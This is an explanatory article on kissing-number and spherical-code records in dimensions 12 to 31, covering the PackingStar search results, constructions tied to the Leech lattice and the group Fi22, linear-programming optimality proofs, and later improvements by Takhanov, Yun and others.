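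The recipe makes this large number less surprising. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to pair the nine crosses in one half with the nine in the other, and each set of 84 extra vectors fits in at least 135 positions. Many of these choices are equivalent because the symmetries of each half can rearrange its crosses in 1,512 ways. Dividing 362,880 × 135² by 1,512² leaves about 2,900 arrangements, or half that if swapping the two halves counts as the same arrangement. This estimate is rough because further symmetries may mix the halves, and the extra vectors can also form other shapes.

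Ma and colleagues call a collection of ties like this an "extremal configuration space". It contains every arrangement with a given dimension, set of allowed cosines and record size, and arrangements that differ only by a rotation or reflection count as one. When the cosine set is finite, the "space" is a finite list, because only finitely many Gram matrices are possible. PackingStar samples from this list, which doesn't show whether it has found every arrangement.

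Two arrangements are the same if reordering the rows and columns of one's Gram matrix gives the other's. There are far too many orderings to try them all, so Ma and colleagues first compare how often each cosine occurs in each row, which they call the "first statistic". PackingStar uses the same counts to cut tables into seeds. If the counts differ, the arrangements must be different. In one of the 1,146-sphere arrangements, for example, 84 spheres touch 100 others, 896 touch 110, 112 touch 116 and 54 touch 122.

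Equal counts don't prove that two arrangements are the same. Ma and colleagues describe three arrangements of 252 vectors, found under a stricter cosine limit, that have the same first statistic. The symmetries of one arrangement divide its vectors into 4 classes, while those of the other two divide them into 20.

### The 840-sphere arrangements in 12 dimensions

Mathematicians used to know of only a few cases where different arrangements tied for a record. Szöllősi's *A computer-aided search for low-dimensional kissing arrangements and medium-dimensional equiangular lines* mentions one in nine dimensions, where a new arrangement by Cohn and Rajagopal matches the record. Takhanov and Yun then found 1,579 arrangements of 840 spheres in 12 dimensions (*Classification of independent sets in signed Johnson graphs*, 2026). They believed this was the first dimension with so many, but PackingStar's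 14-dimensional arrangements had appeared seven months earlier.

Takhanov and Yun's list differs from PackingStar's because it is complete for one type of arrangement. Before scaling, each arrangement has 24 vectors with a single nonzero entry of ±2 and 816 vectors with four entries of ±1. Two of the 816 are too close only if they agree in exactly three nonzero positions, signs included. Takhanov and Yun proved that, for any choice of signs for the 12 coordinates, exactly 51 of the 816 vectors match those signs in their nonzero entries. There are only 17 essentially different ways to choose these 51, so they used those 17 as starting points. An optimisation program then found every way to complete each starting point, excluding each solution before looking for the next.

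As in 14 dimensions, many of the ties come from independent choices. One construction divides the 12 coordinates into two groups of six and fills each group separately with any of seven patterns. It accounts for 1,157 of the 1,579 arrangements.

A large number of ties isn't evidence that a record is the best possible. In 16 dimensions, arrangements of the type Takhanov and Yun studied have at most 2,272 spheres, just over half the record, yet there are 1,054,163 different ones of that size. In 14 dimensions, *Conic optimization for extremal geometry* (2025) gives an upper bound of 3,174, which doesn't rule out arrangements much larger than 1,932.

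### What a catalogue of ties is good for

Arrangements that tie a record can serve as building blocks in higher dimensions. Lin notes that Kravatskiy combined Ganzhinov's 1,932 vectors in 14 dimensions with vectors from the Leech lattice to build a 591,612-sphere arrangement in 38 dimensions. Other 14-dimensional arrangements might fit better in constructions like this.

A tied arrangement can also have more room for new spheres than the original record. Cohn and Li's record in 17 dimensions came from such an arrangement. In 12 dimensions, Takhanov, Assylbekov and Yun reached 841 spheres by starting a numerical search from arrangements they chose for their structure (*Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12 and a place for the 841st sphere*, 2026).

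Takhanov (2026), in *A quaternionic construction behind 841-point kissing arrangement in R^12*, later showed that this record is a slightly deformed version of another 840-sphere arrangement. 816 of the spheres barely move, and the other 24 shift much further to make room for one more. That 840-sphere arrangement was new, since it was neither among the 1,579 nor among those used to start the search.

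A catalogue's variety may therefore matter more than its length. PackingStar's 14-dimensional arrangements could be very similar if most come from rearranging the same blocks. Someone could test their value by shifting the spheres in each arrangement slightly and looking for room for one more, as Takhanov and colleagues did in 12 dimensions. Finding room in any of them would raise the 14-dimensional record to 1,933.

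## What did it find when the spheres must be further apart?

PackingStar raised seven lower bounds for generalized kissing numbers K(n, α), where α, the largest cosine allowed between two vectors, is less than 1/2. The vectors must be at least 70.5 degrees apart when α is 1/3, 75.5 degrees when it is 1/4, and 78.5 degrees when it is 1/5.

| Limit | Dimension | Earlier best | New | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
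| 1/3 | 14 | 240 | 252 | 5.0% |
| 1/3 | 17 | 546 | 578 | 5.9% |
| 1/3 | 18 | 672 | 704 | 4.8% |
| 1/4 | 12 | 79 | 81 | 2.5% |
| 1/4 | 20 | 378 | 405 | 7.1% |
| 1/4 | 21 | 554 | 567 | 2.3% |
| 1/5 | 22 | 338 | 352 | 4.1% |

Ma and colleagues write that the standard databases now include their results. The latest version of their preprint still lists all seven as the best known. The archived edition of Cohn's table of spherical codes can't confirm this because it dates from February 2024, before PackingStar. The result in 22 dimensions may not be PackingStar's own, because one version of the preprint marks it as a human improvement.

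These arrangements are small enough to analyze by hand, and most are closely related to ones mathematicians already knew.

### 81 vectors in 12 dimensions

The most symmetric of the 81-vector arrangements is a product of the Schläfli arrangement, which has 27 vectors in six dimensions, and an equilateral triangle.

The six dimensions are split into three planes, arranged in a cycle. Each plane contains the same equilateral triangle, centered on the origin. Each vector is the sum of a corner of one plane's triangle and the negative of a corner of the next plane's triangle, both scaled to length 1/√2. There are three choices for the first plane and 3 × 3 choices of corners, which gives 27 vectors.

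The cosine between any two of the 27 vectors is 1/4 or −1/2, so it never exceeds 1/4. Two different corners of a triangle have cosine −1/2. If two vectors use the same pair of planes, their cosine is the average of their cosines in those two planes. Each of those is 1 or −1/2, and they can't both be 1 because the vectors are different, so the average is 1/4 or −1/2. If the vectors use different pairs, they share only one plane, where one has a corner and the other has the opposite of a corner. Their cosine in that plane is −1 or 1/2, and the cosine between the full vectors is half of that, −1/2 or 1/4.

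For the product, take each of the 27 vectors u and each corner t = (t₁, t₂) of another triangle, and form the vector (t₁u, t₂u), which has 12 coordinates. The inner product of (t₁u, t₂u) and (s₁v, s₂v) is ⟨t, s⟩⟨u, v⟩, so the cosines simply multiply:

| Compared with a given vector | Cosine | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Same u, different t | −1/2 | 2 |
| Different u, same t | −1/2 | 10 |
| Different u, same t | 1/4 | 16 |
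| Both different | (−1/2)(−1/2) = 1/4 | 20 |
| Both different | (1/4)(−1/2) = −1/8 | 32 |

Every vector therefore touches 36 others, and none has its opposite in the arrangement. The 27 vectors have 51,840 symmetries (rotations and reflections that move the vectors among themselves) and the triangle has 6, so the product has 51,840 × 6 = 311,040.

PackingStar found at least 31 different arrangements of 81 vectors. They all have the same number of vectors at each angle, but their symmetries differ. They are all balanced, a property that John Leech defined in 1957. If the vectors in a balanced arrangement were particles on a sphere, and the forces between them depended only on distance, none would move.

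The previous record of 79 came from a 2024 paper by Mikhail Ganzhinov and Patric Östergård. Both factors of the product are classical, and checking it takes a few lines, so a mathematician could have found this record without a computer.

### 578 vectors in 17 dimensions, and 867 in 18

The 578 vectors are two copies of the 16-dimensional, 288-vector arrangement from the 2011 kissing records, plus two extra vectors. Cohn, de Laat and Leijenhorst (2024), in *Optimality of spherical codes via exact semidefinite programming bounds*, proved that the 288-vector arrangement is optimal for the limit 1/4.

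If the 17th coordinate is height, one extra vector points straight up and the other straight down. The copies, A and B, form layers at heights 1/3 and −1/3:

(√(8/9) a, 1/3) for a in A, and (√(8/9) b, −1/3) for b in B.

The upward vector has cosine 1/3 with every vector in the upper layer and −1/3 with every vector in the lower one. Within a layer, the largest cosine is (8/9)(1/4) + 1/9 = 1/3. Between layers, the cosine is (8/9)⟨a, b⟩ − 1/9, which is at most 1/3 exactly when ⟨a, b⟩ ≤ 1/2. So A and B together must form an ordinary kissing configuration in 16 dimensions.

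The record configuration of 4,320 vectors in 16 dimensions contains suitable pairs of copies of the 288. The cosine between any two of its vectors is at most 1/2, so any two copies inside it work if they share no vectors. Ma and colleagues prove that the maximum number of copies with no vectors in common is 12. PackingStar found four arrangements of 578 vectors, and the most symmetric one uses two copies from the 4,320.

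This structure is fairly weak evidence that 578 is the maximum, though Ma and colleagues consider it strong. The optimality of the 288 shows only that no vector can touch more than 288 others. Two of the 578 vectors touch that many, and the other 576 touch just 149 each.

Ma and colleagues also report a follow-up result in 18 dimensions, with 867 vectors and cosines of at most 5/14, but don't say who found it. It doesn't replace the record of 704 vectors, which meets the stricter limit of 1/3.

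Since 867 is 3 × 288 + 3, there may be three layers instead of two. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be unit vectors pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle in the two extra dimensions. Take three non-overlapping copies of the 288 from the 4,320, and map each vector a in copy i to (√(6/7) a, √(1/7) tᵢ). The largest cosine is (6/7)(1/4) + 1/7 = 5/14 within a layer and (6/7)(1/2) − (1/7)(1/2) = 5/14 between layers. Three more vectors fit in the plane of the triangle, at −t₁, −t₂ and −t₃, for a total of 867.

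The follow-up probably works this way, and if so, it can be improved. With the triangle's corners at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the plane has room for four extra vectors, at 20, 90, 160 and 260 degrees. The closest two are 70 degrees apart, so their cosine is about 0.342. The largest cosine between an extra vector and a layer is cos 20° × √(1/7), or about 0.355. Both are below 5/14, or about 0.357, so the construction gives 868 vectors.

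### From 27 vectors to 891

The most symmetric arrangements of 81, 405 and 567 vectors all fit inside an arrangement of 891 vectors in 22 dimensions that comes from the Leech lattice. In the packing of balls centred on the lattice's points, for any three balls that touch each other, exactly 891 others touch all three. *Uniqueness of the (22,891,1/4) spherical code* (Cohn and Kumar, 2007) gives a new proof that this is the only arrangement of 891 vectors in 22 dimensions that meets the limit 1/4.

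Ma and colleagues describe how the smaller arrangements fit together inside the 891-vector arrangement. It contains 693 copies of the Schläfli arrangement. Any two copies without a common vector determine a third, and the three form the product arrangement of 81 vectors. Suitable sets of nine copies give 243 vectors in 18 dimensions. Two of these 243-vector sets that share an 81-vector arrangement contain 243 + 243 − 81 = 405 vectors and span 20 dimensions. The remaining 486 vectors divide into three sets of 162. Adding one of these sets to the 405 gives 567 vectors in 21 dimensions, and adding all three gives the full 891.

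PackingStar worked upward from its 81-vector seeds. It found several arrangements of 405 and extended the most symmetric of them to 567. The links of the chain have different origins:

| Vectors | Dimension | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 6 | known before PackingStar |
| 81 | 12 | found by PackingStar; people recognised the product |
| 405 | 20 | found by PackingStar |
| 567 | 21 | found by PackingStar |
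| 891 | 22 | known before PackingStar |
| 142,155 | 78 | derived by people |

The 891 vectors are also related to the construction in 17 dimensions. Removing 12 non-overlapping copies of the 288 from the 4,320 vectors in 16 dimensions leaves 864, which form 27 crosses of 32 vectors each. The cosines between vectors from two different crosses are either all ±1/4 or a mix of 0 and ±1/2. Ma and colleagues found that these two kinds of pairs of crosses follow the same pattern as the cosines 1/4 and −1/2 in the Schläfli arrangement.

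We can therefore match each cross with a Schläfli vector u. This gives 891 vectors in 6 + 16 = 22 dimensions: the 27 vectors (u, 0) and the 864 vectors (−u/2, (√3/2) x), where x is in the cross matched to u. For example, if two vectors come from crosses with cosines of ±1/4, the cosine between them is (1/4)(1/4) ± (3/4)(1/4), which is 1/4 or −1/8. The other cases also stay within the limit, so by the uniqueness theorem this must be the arrangement from the Leech lattice.

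### What it means to realize the group Fi22

A group here is a collection of symmetries that can be carried out one after another. The 60 rotations that move a regular icosahedron's 12 corners among themselves form a group called A5. The corners are a spherical arrangement that realizes A5, because each rotation in the group rearranges them differently.

A5 is a simple group, which means it can't be broken down into smaller groups, much as a prime number can't be factored. Fi22 is a far larger simple group, with about 64.6 trillion elements. To realize Fi22, Ma and colleagues needed a set of vectors that its elements rearrange in the same way.

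Once the group acts on a space, we can get such a set by picking any unit vector and collecting all its images, though most vectors have trillions of them. Ma and colleagues chose a vector in 78 dimensions that about 454 million elements of Fi22 leave in place, so it has only 142,155 different images. The cosine of the angle between any two of these images is at most 1/4.

They predicted this number before they had the vectors. The symmetries of the 891 vectors are closely related to a smaller group in the same family as Fi22, so they looked for an arrangement made of overlapping copies of the 891. A known network associated with Fi22 has 3,510 points, each linked to 693 others. Ma and colleagues treated each point as a copy of the 891 and supposed that linked copies share 27 vectors and other copies share none. Within one copy, each vector then lies in 693 × 27 / 891 = 21 of the overlaps,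 so it belongs to 22 copies altogether. The total number of vectors is

3,510 × 891 / 22 = 142,155.

Published tables of finite groups show that Fi22 acts on a set of exactly this size. Ma and colleagues then used a known 78-dimensional representation of the group, which describes its elements as rotations and reflections, to turn the set into vectors. PackingStar's arrangements of 81, 405 and 567 inspired the idea, but people did the last step using existing group theory.

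The 142,155 vectors are not a record for 78 dimensions, because Ma and colleagues found gaps where at least one more would fit with all cosines still at most 1/4. The arrangement interests them because each vector has exactly 154 others at 120 degrees. They ask whether it is the only arrangement in 78 dimensions with all cosines at most 1/4 and at least 154 such neighbours for every vector. If it is, these two conditions on angles are enough to define Fi22.

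### More records from slices of known arrangements

The records with 704 and 352 vectors also have versions that are slices of larger known arrangements. A slice is all the vectors of an arrangement that lie in a chosen lower-dimensional space through the centre.

PackingStar extended a 512-vector arrangement in 16 dimensions to 704 vectors in 18 dimensions, in several ways. Only the most symmetric result is a slice of a larger arrangement of 4,600 vectors in 23 dimensions, which comes from the balls that touch both balls of a touching pair in the Leech packing.

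The 352 vectors are a slice of a 552-vector arrangement in 23 dimensions. They point both ways along 176 lines, and every pair of lines meets at the same angle. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that mathematicians already knew this system of lines, but nobody had listed it as a record for the limit 1/5.

Five of the seven records (81, 405, 567, 704 and 352) could be obtained as slices of older arrangements. PackingStar filled these gaps in the tables, but reaching those sizes didn't require new geometry. Its less symmetric versions are more original, since many aren't slices of the larger arrangements.

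The 252 vectors in 14 dimensions combine two known seven-dimensional arrangements. One has 56 vectors and comes from the Fano plane, a system of seven points and seven lines. Each line contains three points, and any two lines share one. Each point stands for a coordinate, and each line gives the eight vectors with ±1/√3 in its three coordinates and zeros elsewhere. These 56 vectors occupy the first seven of the 14 coordinates.

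To build the other 196 vectors, the construction splits the 126-vector kissing configuration into nine crosses of 14 vectors and assigns a different cross to each of the first seven coordinates. For every vector x in a coordinate's cross, it puts ±1/√3 in that coordinate and √(2/3) x in the last seven coordinates, which gives 7 × 2 × 14 = 196 vectors.

There are 181,440 ways to assign the crosses, but they produce only three different arrangements. Ma and colleagues call this recipe "Cohn's construction" and thank Henry Cohn for his suggestions on generalized kissing configurations. PackingStar also found arrangements of 252 vectors that the recipe can't produce, in which some vectors have no opposite.

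After seeing how many records were slices, Ma and colleagues searched directly for more slices. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines the best candidates, to look for spaces that contain many vectors of a known arrangement. Filling the holes in some of these slices, and in layers between them, gave 25 more lower bounds in dimensions 13 to 22, with limits other than 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. The largest gain was in 17 dimensions with the limit 5/13, where the bound rose by about a third, from 768 to 1,026.

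PackingStar's largest gain among the seven original records was 7 percent. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because mathematicians have probably paid less attention to limits such as 5/13 than to 1/3 or 1/4. Still, for arrangements related to the Leech lattice, searching for slices may find records more efficiently than building arrangements one vector at a time.

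## Which of the arrangements are proved best possible?

Ma and colleagues proved that four of PackingStar's arrangements are the largest possible with their lists of cosines: 81 vectors in 12 dimensions, 405 in 20, 567 in 21 and 352 in 22. Each proof takes only a few lines with Delsarte's linear-programming bound. Ma and colleagues have no such proof for the seven kissing records, or for the arrangements of 1,146, 252, 578 and 704 vectors.

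### How the linear-programming bound works

The bound comes from estimating a sum in two ways. For any N unit vectors in n dimensions and a polynomial f, the sum runs over all N² ordered pairs of vectors, including each vector paired with itself. Each pair contributes the value of f at the cosine of the angle between its two vectors.

A vector's cosine with itself is 1, so the N self-pairs contribute Nf(1). If f is zero or negative at every allowed cosine, the other pairs can't increase the total, so it is at most Nf(1).

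For a suitable f, the total is also at least c₀N², where c₀ is the average of f over the sphere. To compute this average, fix one unit vector, let a second range evenly over all directions, and average f of their cosine. If c₀ is positive, combining the two estimates gives

N ≤ f(1)/c₀.

The lower estimate is easy to prove for f(t) = t. The average is 0 because opposite directions cancel, and the sum of all the cosines is the squared length of the sum of the vectors, which can't be negative.

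For f(t) = t², the average is 1/n, because the squares of a unit vector's n coordinates add up to 1. To show that the total is at least N²/n, let M be the n-by-n table whose entry in row i and column j is the sum, over all N vectors, of coordinate i times coordinate j. The squares of M's entries add up to the total. The n diagonal entries add up to N, so their squares alone add up to at least N²/n.

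The estimate fails for f(t) = −t², so the signs matter. To keep track of them, mathematicians write f as a weighted sum of Gegenbauer polynomials, one for each degree:

G₀ = 1, G₁ = t, G₂ = (nt² − 1)/(n − 1), G₃ = ((n + 2)t³ − 3t)/(n − 1), …

All of these except G₀ average zero over the sphere. Their totals over all pairs are never negative, for the same reason as with f(t) = t. For each degree k, we can turn every unit vector x into a longer list of numbers F(x), so that Gₖ of the cosine between x and y is the inner product of F(x) and F(y). The total is then the squared length of the sum of all the F(x). Pfender and Ziegler derive this from a classical theorem about functions on the sphere.

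So if f = c₀ + c₁G₁ + c₂G₂ + … and no coefficient is negative, the total is at least c₀N². The method is called linear programming because the conditions on f are linear inequalities in its coefficients. A computer can search for the coefficients that give the lowest bound.

### The 352 vectors in 22 dimensions

The cosines here are −1, −1/5 and 1/5. The simplest polynomial that is zero at all three is

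f(t) = (t + 1)(t² − 1/25) = t³ + t² − t/25 − 1/25.

Its value at 1 is 2 × 24/25 = 48/25. Odd powers of t average zero and t² averages 1/22, so c₀ = 1/22 − 1/25 = 3/550. The bound is

(48/25)/(3/550) = 352.

The other coefficients still need to be checked. In 22 dimensions, t² = 1/22 + (21/22)G₂ and t³ = (1/8)G₁ + (7/8)G₃. The coefficient of G₁ is therefore 1/8 − 1/25 = 17/200, and the coefficients of G₂ and G₃ are 21/22 and 7/8. All three are positive, which completes the proof.

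The calculation also determines how many vectors lie at each angle from a given vector. If N equals the bound, the totals for G₁, G₂ and G₃ must all be zero, and so must the sums of the lists F(x). Then, for each vector, the values of G₁, G₂ and G₃ at its cosines with all 352 vectors, including itself, also add up to zero. The only solution is one vector at cosine −1, 175 at −1/5 and 175 at 1/5. So every arrangement of 352 vectors with these cosines contains the opposite of each of its vectors.

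This optimality result is not really new because, as Ma and colleagues note, the kind of line system behind the 352 vectors automatically meets the linear-programming bound.

They also considered the cosines −3/5, −1/5 and 1/5 in 22 dimensions. Here the linear-programming bound is 371, which doesn't rule out an arrangement larger than 352. They lowered it to 336 with a semidefinite-programming bound, which takes triples of vectors into account as well as pairs. Three unit vectors with pairwise cosines u, v and w exist only if

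1 + 2uvw − u² − v² − w² ≥ 0.

If all three cosines are −3/5, the left side is −0.512, so no three vectors can all be at that angle to one another. A method that only counts pairs can't use this fact. The bound of 336 is exact because a known arrangement in 21 dimensions has 336 vectors with these cosines.

The 336 comes from a large computer calculation, so a reader can't check it by hand. Ma and colleagues' table of semidefinite bounds covers the four arrangements that the simpler method already settles, but not this case.

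### One polynomial for 81, 405 and 567

The other three arrangements share the cosines −1/2, −1/8 and 1/4, so one polynomial works for all of them:

p(t) = (t + 1/2)(t + 1/8)(t − 1/4) = t³ + (3/8)t² − (3/32)t − 1/64.

Its value at 1 is (3/2)(9/8)(3/4) = 81/64. Its average is 3/(8n) − 1/64 = (24 − n)/(64n), so the bound is

N ≤ 81n/(24 − n).

This gives 81 for n = 12, 405 for n = 20 and 567 for n = 21, exactly the sizes PackingStar found.

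The coefficient of G₁ needs checking because p contains −(3/32)t. In n dimensions, t³ contributes 3/(n + 2) to this coefficient, for a total of

3/(n + 2) − 3/32 = 3(30 − n)/(32(n + 2)),

which is positive below 30 dimensions. The coefficients of G₂ and G₃ are always positive in two or more dimensions. The average is positive only below 24 dimensions, so the proof works there and nowhere higher.

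The formula also gives 27 in six dimensions and 891 in 22, the sizes of the known arrangements at either end of the chain that contains PackingStar's three. As with the 352, any arrangement that reaches the bound must have a fixed number of vectors at each angle, which explains why PackingStar's different arrangements of 81 all have the same number at each angle.

### Arrangements that use other cosines

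These proofs don't determine the generalized kissing numbers, because those allow every cosine up to the limit. For pairs with cosines between −1/2 and −1/8, the first factor of p is positive and the other two are negative, so p is positive. Such pairs can increase the total, so the upper estimate fails.

Besides the three listed cosines, the proof covers any cosine below −1/2 or between −1/8 and 1/4, because p is negative there too. An arrangement of more than 81 vectors in 12 dimensions would therefore need at least one cosine strictly between −1/2 and −1/8.

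In 16 dimensions, the formula allows at most 162 vectors, but the arrangement used in the Leech subsets has 288 and also keeps every cosine at or below 1/4. The formula's limit doesn't apply to this arrangement because its cosines include −1/4, where p is 1/64.

To bound all arrangements, we need a polynomial that is never positive from −1 up to the limit. Squaring a factor achieves this, because the polynomial then touches zero without changing sign. The table gives a suitable polynomial for each of the four cases and the bound that follows from it:

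| Dimension and limit | Maximum with the listed cosines | Upper bound with any cosines up to the limit | Polynomial for the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, limit 1/4 | 81 | 129 | (t + 1)(t + 2/7)²(t − 1/4) |
| 20, limit 1/4 | 405 | 646 | (t + 1/2)²(t + 1/8)²(t − 1/4) |
| 21, limit 1/4 | 567 | 758 | (t + 1/2)²(t + 1/8)²(t − 1/4) |
| 22, limit 1/5 | 352 | 465 | (t + 1)(t + 1/5)²(t − 1/5) |

Better polynomials or semidefinite bounds may lower these figures, but nobody has brought them down to the sizes PackingStar found. In 22 dimensions, however, the polynomial used for 20 and 21 dimensions gives an upper bound of exactly 891, so the 891-vector arrangement is optimal among all arrangements with cosines no greater than 1/4.

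Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the unrestricted problems are open. They suggest that their four arrangements may be optimal there too, because the arrangements are symmetric and the same cosines keep recurring. The recurrence is weak evidence, because arrangements of 135 vectors in 15 dimensions and 243 vectors in 18 dimensions have the same three cosines and also reach the formula's bound, yet the team's tables mark both as smaller than the best known arrangements with limit 1/4.

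Even with a fixed list of cosines, the method often gives an upper bound larger than the number of vectors found. In 14 dimensions, the versions of the 252-vector arrangement that contain the opposite of every vector have cosines −1, −1/3, 0 and 1/3. The polynomial t(t + 1)(t² − 1/9), which is zero at all four, gives a bound of 325.

### A conditional proof in 78 dimensions

Ma and colleagues also proved a result about the 142,155 vectors that realize the group Fi22, using a polynomial of degree 7 with average 1. The polynomial is 0 at four of the arrangement's five cosines and −1,701 at the fifth, which is −1/2. Its value at 1 is 404,109. On its own, the polynomial shows only that an arrangement with these cosines has at most 404,109 vectors.

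The bound becomes exact if every vector has at least 154 others at cosine −1/2, as it does in this arrangement. Each vector then contributes at most

404,109 − 154 × 1,701 = 142,155

to the total, so N is at most 142,155. The proof depends on the requirement of 154 neighbours, which excludes many arrangements.

### No proof in dimensions 25 to 31

Nobody has proved any of the kissing records in dimensions 25 to 31 optimal, even among arrangements restricted to a fixed list of cosines. In the first version of their preprint, Ma and colleagues conjectured that their 25-dimensional configuration might be the largest possible. Their evidence was that their searches had converged and that the result had a clear geometric structure, but neither gives an upper bound. Takhanov and Yun have since disproved the conjecture.

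The polynomial that settles 24 dimensions is

(t − 1/2)(t − 1/4)²t²(t + 1/4)²(t + 1/2)²(t + 1).

It is never positive between −1 and 1/2, so it also applies to kissing configurations in higher dimensions, but its average over the sphere shrinks quickly. From 28 dimensions the average is negative and the polynomial gives no bound at all. Mathematicians have found much better bounds by other means, and the table compares both with PackingStar's records, using the upper bounds in Cohn's table:

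| Dimension | PackingStar's record | Best upper bound | Bound from the 24-dimensional polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 197,056 | 265,006 | about 312,000 |
| 27 | 200,044 | 522,212 | about 1.34 million |
| 30 | 220,440 | 1,537,707 | none |

A better polynomial is unlikely to prove that 197,056 is the maximum in 25 dimensions for the configuration's list of cosines. If the coefficient of G₂ is positive, the bound can be exact only for vectors spread evenly over all directions, so the squares of their coordinates along any axis would have to add up to 197,056/25, or about 7,882. Along the 25th axis of PackingStar's configuration, only the 992 lifted vectors have a nonzero coordinate, and its square is 1/3, so the sum is about 331. Leech lifting leaves almost all the vectors in the original 24 dimensions, so its configurations are poorly suited to the method that proved the Leech configuration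 optimal.

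## Do the records still stand?

No, Takhanov and Yun surpassed all seven of PackingStar's kissing number records in September 2026, ten months after the first PackingStar preprint. They started from PackingStar's arrangements and moved some of the spheres to make room for a few more.

| Dimension | PackingStar | Takhanov and Yun | Added | What they moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 197,056 | 197,058 | 2 | height of the lifted vectors |
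| 26 | 198,550 | 198,552 | 2 | lifted and auxiliary vectors together |
| 27 | 200,044 | 200,046 | 2 | lifted and auxiliary vectors together |
| 28 | 204,520 | 204,522 | 2 | lifted and auxiliary vectors together |
| 29 | 209,496 | 209,497 | 1 | lifted and auxiliary vectors together |
| 30 | 220,440 | 220,442 | 2 | lifted vectors, in two steps |
| 31 | 238,350 | 238,354 | 4 | extra coordinates of the lifted vectors |

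These gains total 15 spheres, compared with the 7,422 that PackingStar added to the records of 2016. Other people have since raised the records in dimensions 25 and 27 much further.

### Turning one part against the other

In Leech lifting, the spheres of the bulk (the Leech vectors left in place) never touch the lifted or auxiliary spheres. The closest such pairs are 65.9 degrees apart (a cosine of 1/√6, or about 0.41), and the minimum allowed is 60 degrees.

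This slack lets the lifted and auxiliary vectors rotate together while the bulk stays fixed. The rotation doesn't change any angle inside either part, and it creates no overlaps between spheres if it turns no vector by more than 5.9 degrees. A new sphere needs a place that both parts leave free, and a rotation can line up a gap in one part with a gap in the other.

Takhanov and Yun search for the rotation and the new sphere at the same time. Let B be the bulk, M the set of lifted and auxiliary vectors, Q a rotation of the whole space and x the direction of the new sphere. The problem is to

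minimize, over x and Q, the largest value of ⟨x, y⟩ for y in B or QM,

subject to ⟨b, Qm⟩ ≤ 1/2 for every b in B and m in M.

If the largest cosine is 1/2 or less, the new sphere fits, whether or not it is the true minimum.

In 26 dimensions, a rotation has 325 adjustable numbers and x has 25, while the constraint covers about 583 million pairs. For very small changes in x and Q, every cosine changes almost linearly. The program therefore solves a linear problem to find the best short step, takes that step and repeats. Once it finds a gap, it fixes the rotation and tests whether a second sphere fits on the opposite side. A second sphere fits in dimensions 26, 27 and 28, but not in 29. In dimensions 25, 30 and 31 this search found no gap, but one may still exist.

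The rotations are long decimals, but only pairs of spheres from different parts need a numerical check. Most pairs that touch exactly, where rounding could hide an overlap, are inside B or inside M, and the rotation leaves their cosines unchanged. In 27 dimensions, the new spheres have a cosine of at most 0.4585 with all the others, so they are at least 62.7 degrees from their nearest neighbours. The tightest pairs are between the bulk and the rotated vectors, with a cosine of about 0.49999998. The gap between that and the limit of 0.5 is far larger than the rounding error of ordinary 16-digit arithmetic. Takhanov and Yun also account for the error from storing the rotation and the coordinates as decimals.

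### Two more spheres in 25 dimensions

In 25 dimensions, Takhanov and Yun needed no rotation, and the whole proof can be checked by hand. PackingStar's arrangement replaces each of 496 Leech vectors u with two copies, one on each side of the 24-dimensional space:

(√(1 − h²) u, h) and (√(1 − h²) u, −h),

where the height h is 1/√3, or about 0.577. The natural places for two extra spheres are the poles, (0, 1) and (0, −1). But the cosine between a pole and the nearest lifted vectors is h, so the poles fit only if h is at most 1/2.

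Lowering the lifted vectors brings the two copies of each u closer together. Their cosine is 1 − 2h², which is at most 1/2 only if h is at least 1/2. The height therefore has to be exactly 1/2, and the lifted vectors become (√3/2 u, ±1/2). Any two of the 496 vectors have a cosine of at most 1/4, which gives these limits:

| Pair | Largest possible cosine |
|---|---|
| Two bulk vectors | 1/2 |
| Bulk and lifted | (√3/2)(1/2) ≈ 0.43 |
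| Lifted, same u, opposite sides | 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 |
| Lifted, different u, same side | (3/4)(1/4) + 1/4 = 7/16 |
| Lifted, different u, opposite sides | (3/4)(1/4) − 1/4 = −1/16 |
| Pole and bulk | 0 |
| Pole and lifted | 1/2 |
| The two poles | −1 |

No pair exceeds 1/2. The total is

(196,560 − 496) + 2 × 496 + 2 = 197,058.

At the old height, neighbours on the same side touched and the two copies of each vector had room to spare. The new height brings the two copies together until they touch, spreads the neighbours apart, and leaves room for the poles.

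This disproves Ma and colleagues' conjecture that 197,056 might be the maximum. The converged searches they cited as evidence looked only for a good subset of the Leech vectors. The lifting formula kept the height constant, so a longer search of the same kind would not have changed it.

The step was also possible long before PackingStar, because the range of heights that Cohn and colleagues gave in 2011 includes 1/2. Applying it to the subset of 488 that Kallal and colleagues found would have raised the 2016 record from 197,048 to 197,050.

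### Dimensions 30 and 31

In 31 dimensions, Takhanov and Yun rotated only the seven extra coordinates of the lifted vectors. The bulk has zeros in those coordinates, so its cosines with the lifted vectors don't change at all. The 126 auxiliary vectors stay fixed, and they leave 56 equally deep holes in the seven extra dimensions. For a hole in direction v, the candidates for new spheres are

(u/2, (√3/2) v) and (−u/2, (√3/2) v),

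where u is any unit vector in the original 24 dimensions. Their cosine with each other is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, and neither comes too close to the bulk or the auxiliary vectors. Only the lifted vectors can be in the way. The search found one rotation that works for two opposite holes, each with its own u, which gives four new spheres.

More spheres may fit here. The cosine between two different holes is at most 1/3, so candidates from different holes have a cosine of at most (3/4)(1/3) + 1/4 = 1/2. If a single rotation allowed a suitable u for every hole, all 56 pairs would be compatible and would add 112 spheres instead of four.

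In 30 dimensions, neither kind of rotation was enough alone. Takhanov and Yun first rotated the extra coordinates of the lifted vectors, which ended all their contacts with the auxiliary vectors. They then rotated the lifted vectors as a whole, leaving everything else fixed. This turns some vectors by about 15 degrees, well beyond what the general slack guarantees. They prove that they need to check only the pairs of bulk and lifted vectors whose original Leech vectors touched. For these, the largest cosine is just below 0.4999998.

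### Larger gains in dimensions 25 and 27

Within days, Yang and colleagues reported 197,580 spheres in 25 dimensions and 201,567 in 27. They used Qiushi Engine, an AI system from Zhejiang University that did the searches, the mathematical analysis and the checking. In each dimension, it added one sphere to an arrangement that someone else had posted online. Alexey Kravatskiy had posted the one in 25 dimensions, and a contributor named Lindow had posted the one in 27.

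Kravatskiy's arrangement also has lifted vectors at height 1/2 and both poles, but it doesn't keep the lifted vectors in Leech directions. At this height, two vectors on the same side can have a cosine of up to 1/3 before lifting. Cosines between Leech vectors jump from 1/4 to 1/2, so the room between 1/4 and 1/3 helps only if the vectors can shift slightly.

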